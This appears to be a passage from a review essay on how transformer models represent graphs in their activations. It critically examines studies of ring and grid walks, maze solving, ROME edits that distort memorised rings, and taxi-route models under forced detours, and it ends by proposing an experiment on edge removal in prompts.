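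The formula holds only for small edits, and cutting a ring is a large one, as effective resistance shows. Halving the weight of the edge between nodes 6 and 1 raises the resistance between them from 0.83 to 1.43. Reducing the weight to a tenth of its original value raises the resistance to 3.33, and removing the edge raises it to 5. So a model that gradually reduces the weight of an old edge will keep something close to a ring until the edge is nearly gone.

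### Averages that mix old and new text

If the graph changes inside the window of text over which researchers average a word's activations, the average mixes activations from the old and new graphs and matches neither. Cutting the edge between nodes 1 and 6, for example, moves them from one hop apart to five. In neighbour mixing, a simple model of the activations, the squared distance between their averages is 1 before the cut and 4 after it. If half of each word's occurrences in the window come from before the cut, the squared distance is 2.25. An ordinary pair two hops apart has a squared distance of 2.5, so the averages make nodes 1 and 6 look about two hops apart.

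A shorter window removes this problem, but the model's attention still reaches back to the old text and blends it with the new. Suppose a predictor counts all the text equally and has read 1,000 words from the ring when the text switches to the line. It has seen node 1 about 167 times, followed by node 6 about 83 times. On the line, node 1 makes up a tenth of the words, so the predictor needs about 6,700 more words before its estimated probability of a move from node 1 to node 6 drops from 50% to 10%.

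An ideal observer who knew that edges could disappear would need far less. On an intact ring, a walk crosses that edge on half of its visits to either end, so seven visits without a crossing would happen less than 1% of the time. After the edge is removed and the ring becomes a line, seven such visits take about 35 words. A new edge is even easier to detect, because one crossing reveals it.

Models can learn to forget old transitions when the text marks a change. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) trained a one-layer Mamba on sequences of two symbols whose transition probabilities changed each time a special token appeared. The model learned to erase its transition counts at that token. Its training data contained many marked changes, but a walk on a ring that loses an edge has no token marking the loss.

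### Grid and ring walks in one text

Two graphs can also compete without either changing. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a text made of 100-token segments, each from a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a 16-node ring. They varied the share of ring segments and argued from the results that the model both copies moves and infers the structure of each graph.

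In one version, the two graphs used the same sixteen words. When each graph supplied half the text, the two layouts appeared in separate principal components. The researchers write that copying circuits would instead produce a single blend, and they stress that the two layouts occupy orthogonal subspaces.

Principal components are orthogonal for any data, so that part of the result carries no information. A blend of the two layouts can also leave both visible. If the layouts are unrelated, one round of neighbour mixing on such a text multiplies the grid's main patterns by about 1.39 and the ring's by about 1.46, compared with about 1 for a typical unrelated pattern. Both layouts would then appear among the leading components, much as the calendar and the shuffled week did in Park and colleagues' experiment.

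The averaging also makes it unclear whether the model ever represents both layouts at once. Each word's vector is averaged over grid and ring segments, so it would contain both layouts even if the model represented only the grid while reading one segment and only the ring while reading the next. Averaging the two kinds of segment separately would show whether a single activation ever contains both.

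The paper's own measure of structure doesn't support the plots either. It is a version of normalised Dirichlet energy, so it should fall as a layout forms. It rose from 0.785 early in the text to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, which is not a clear change given the uncertainty of 0.076. Unrelated vectors of equal length would score about 1.07, and one round of mixing on a 16-node ring would score 0.40. The leading components may have become more orderly while the rest of the activation did not, but the energy doesn't show this.

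The behavioural argument is that the model needs more text to commit to the grid than to the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute this to a bias against complex graphs and say that copying would not produce the difference. They define a graph's complexity as its number of edges times the number of bits needed to name a node. Both graphs have sixteen nodes, so naming a node takes four bits, and the complexities, 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring, are just the edge counts multiplied by four.

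Copying would produce the same order. The grid has 48 possible moves and the ring has 32, so after equal amounts of text each ring move has appeared 1.5 times as often. A walk also returns to the word from two steps earlier half the time on the ring and a third of the time on the grid, so a copying circuit has more recent examples to use on the ring. Separate curves for the two graphs, like those Kapl and colleagues use to mark when copying becomes possible, would be a better baseline than assuming that copying is equally fast on both.

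Patching gave the largest effects. Inserting the last activation from a grid text into a ring text that ended in the same word moved the model's preference 60% of the way to the grid's neighbours at layer 16 and 99% of the way at layer 30. It also raised the scores of neighbours whose edges had never appeared in the ring text, which the paper treats as evidence against copying. But those edges could appear many times in the grid text, so the inserted activation may already have contained answers copied from it.

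Steering is harder to explain by copying, because it adds the same vector to every text. The 45% shift required adding five times the average difference between grid and ring activations, and adding it once shifted the preference by only 9%. The vector might also encode something simpler than the graph. A walk on the grid visits a central word twice as often as a corner word, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally. If the words kept their places from text to text, a vector that made central words more likely would favour grid neighbours at most nodes. Neither of the paper's controls rules this out, but assigning the words to new places in each text would.

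### Storing edges instead of positions

A model could avoid rearranging a layout by storing each edge separately and working out routes when it needs them. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) found something like this in two six-layer transformers. Each model read a maze as a shuffled list of connections, separated by semicolons, and wrote out the path. The models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

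Attention heads in the first layer copied each connection's two cells to the semicolon after it. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In one model, a single feature marked each connection. In the other, each connection had its own feature, and all connections shared a general one.

To add a connection, the researchers switched its feature on at every semicolon. The model often wrote the path that would be correct in the altered maze. Changing one feature could therefore redirect a whole route without the researchers moving any other node or updating any distance.

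Adding connections worked better than removing them, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. However, only one of the two models provides a real comparison between adding and removing. To test removal in the other model, they gave it mazes with an extra connection and switched that connection off. Every removal failed because the extra text alone made the list of connections too long for the model to handle. The same model could often handle an additional connection if it was added through the activations instead of the text, so its limit was in reading long lists rather than in planning.

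### Editing a graph in the weights

Changing a graph that a model has memorised means changing the model's weights. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. The training text stated which entity was one to four places away from another, in either direction. The model recalled 94% to 99% of these facts, depending on the ring, and its activations also formed rings.

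The researchers then used ROME, which overwrites a single fact by changing a model's weights. For example, they replaced an entity's clockwise neighbour with an entity one to four places away from the correct answer. To measure the damage, they computed the distance between each pair of entities' activations before and after the edit, then divided the overall size of the changes by the overall size of the original distances.

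The table shows the average results for a ring that the method was supposed to leave alone:

| Places between old and new answer | Change in recall | Distortion of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 points | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | 27.28 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering" and conclude that it grows with how far the edit moves an answer. The damage does increase with distance, but nearly all of the increase comes between one place and two, and recall is no worse at four places than at three.

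Unlike cutting an edge, these edits make the graph contradict itself. Each one changes an entity's clockwise neighbour but leaves the facts about entities two, three and four places away describing the old ring, so no arrangement of the entities satisfies all the facts. Contradiction can't fully explain the drop in recall, though, because edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered recall by about 22 points.

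The distortion score also can't distinguish damage from a successful update. If a model stored exact hop distances and changed them correctly when the six-node ring became a line, its score would be 0.65, not 0. The evidence for damage is convincing because recall collapsed at the same time. Across edited models, the distortion accounted for 90.5% of the variation in accuracy loss.

It is less certain whether the distorted layout causes the errors. A more distant answer may require a larger weight change, which could damage the layout and the recall independently. Nishi and colleagues consider their evidence compelling but don't claim proof. Testing random weight changes of the same size as ROME's would help separate the two explanations.

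They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when they used a related method to insert 36 false facts about the order of the months. As the error in the false answers grew from one month to three, the ring of months in the activations became more distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning test.

### Detours on an unchanged map

A planner can also fail when something pushes it off its route, even if the graph stays the same. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, represented as a directed graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest paths and others from random walks. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal.

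The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes fell as follows:

| Chance of a forced turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

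The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn would force at least one detour on roughly a third of routes of that length. Almost a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk model, trained on taxi routes that wandered everywhere, was much more robust. However, when the forced turn was the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability, its success rate fell to 51% at the highest detour rate.

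Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the true map.

Beckmann and colleagues, who found the goal compass in this random-walk model, dispute that conclusion. They could identify the taxi's intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi as being next to the goal. The model then chose the correct final move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted the features of random intersections.

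They argue that the map is sound but the model sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. The features for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong one can dominate. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary routes meet both conditions, but forced turns can lead the taxi into them.

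When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, success under detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but the change fixed only about a quarter of the failures. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the shortest-path model, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections.

Even the random-walk model's map reflects legal moves more than distance. Groups of similar intersection features matched groups with the same legal moves (agreement score 0.574) much better than they matched areas of the city (0.192). Two distant corners with the same exits may therefore have more similar activations than two corners on the same block.

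### The missing experiment

The taxi models never encountered a closed street. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) changed the graph partway through a prompt. In one problem, room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with $50 in room 6. The prompt then says that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, so the best first choice switches from room 2 to room 1.

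GPT-4 scored 0.60 on problems with changed connections, 0.55 on detours and 0.56 on shortcuts. It scored 0.58 on comparable problems without a change, so the changes seem to have had little effect on its score. These results are for a model from 2023 and are based only on its answers.

*CostBench* (2025) bans one of an agent's tools during a task, which removes edges from the graph. It scores the agent fairly by comparing each stretch of its plan with the cheapest route on the graph at that time. However, it too measures behaviour rather than activations.

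No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added or removed an edge partway through a prompt and then checked whether the distances between activations changed to match. Luo and colleagues came closest by comparing maze prompts that differ in one newly seen obstacle, but they examined predicted distances to a goal rather than a layout of the nodes.

A ring of ten words would be enough for a first test. The model would read a long walk around the ring, then a sentence saying that the link between words 10 and 1 is closed. No moves would follow the sentence, so the model couldn't learn of the change by counting them. A control prompt would name the same two words but leave the link open.

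An activation can reflect only the text before it, so the words in the original walk will keep their old layout. The prompt therefore needs to repeat all ten words in random order after the sentence, and the researchers should measure only those repetitions.

Words 2 and 9 are the most useful pair. Removing the edge between words 10 and 1 raises the graph distance between 2 and 9 from three hops to seven, although neither word loses an edge. If their activations move apart more than in the control, the activations reflect more than which two words are no longer neighbours. Words 3 and 8 are five hops apart before and after the change, so the distance between their activations should stay the same.

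The model would then have to name the first step of the shortest route from word 2 to word 9. The answer changes from word 1 to word 3, but both remain legal moves, so knowing the edges at word 2 isn't enough. The prompt might need a few worked examples on other pairs. Matsutani and colleagues found that removing the layout from the activations tended to hurt answers more when the prompt contained 16 examples than when it contained none, while removing random directions showed the opposite trend.

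If the layout and the answer both changed, the researchers could restore only the old distance between words 2 and 9 in the activations and see whether the model went back to choosing word 1. The reverse test, in which a sentence joins the ends of a line, would show whether models add an edge more easily than they remove one.
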